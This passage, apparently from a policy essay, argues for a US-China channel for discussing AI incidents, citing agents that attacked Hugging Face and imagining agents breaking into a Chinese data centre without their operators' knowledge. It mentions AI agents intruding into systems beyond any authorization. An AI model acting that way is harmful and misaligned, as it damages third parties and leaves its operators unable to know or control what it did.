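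A channel for discussing incidents could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether the American government had sent them. American officials could deny it, but they would have trouble proving it, and they might first have to ask the company what its agents had done.
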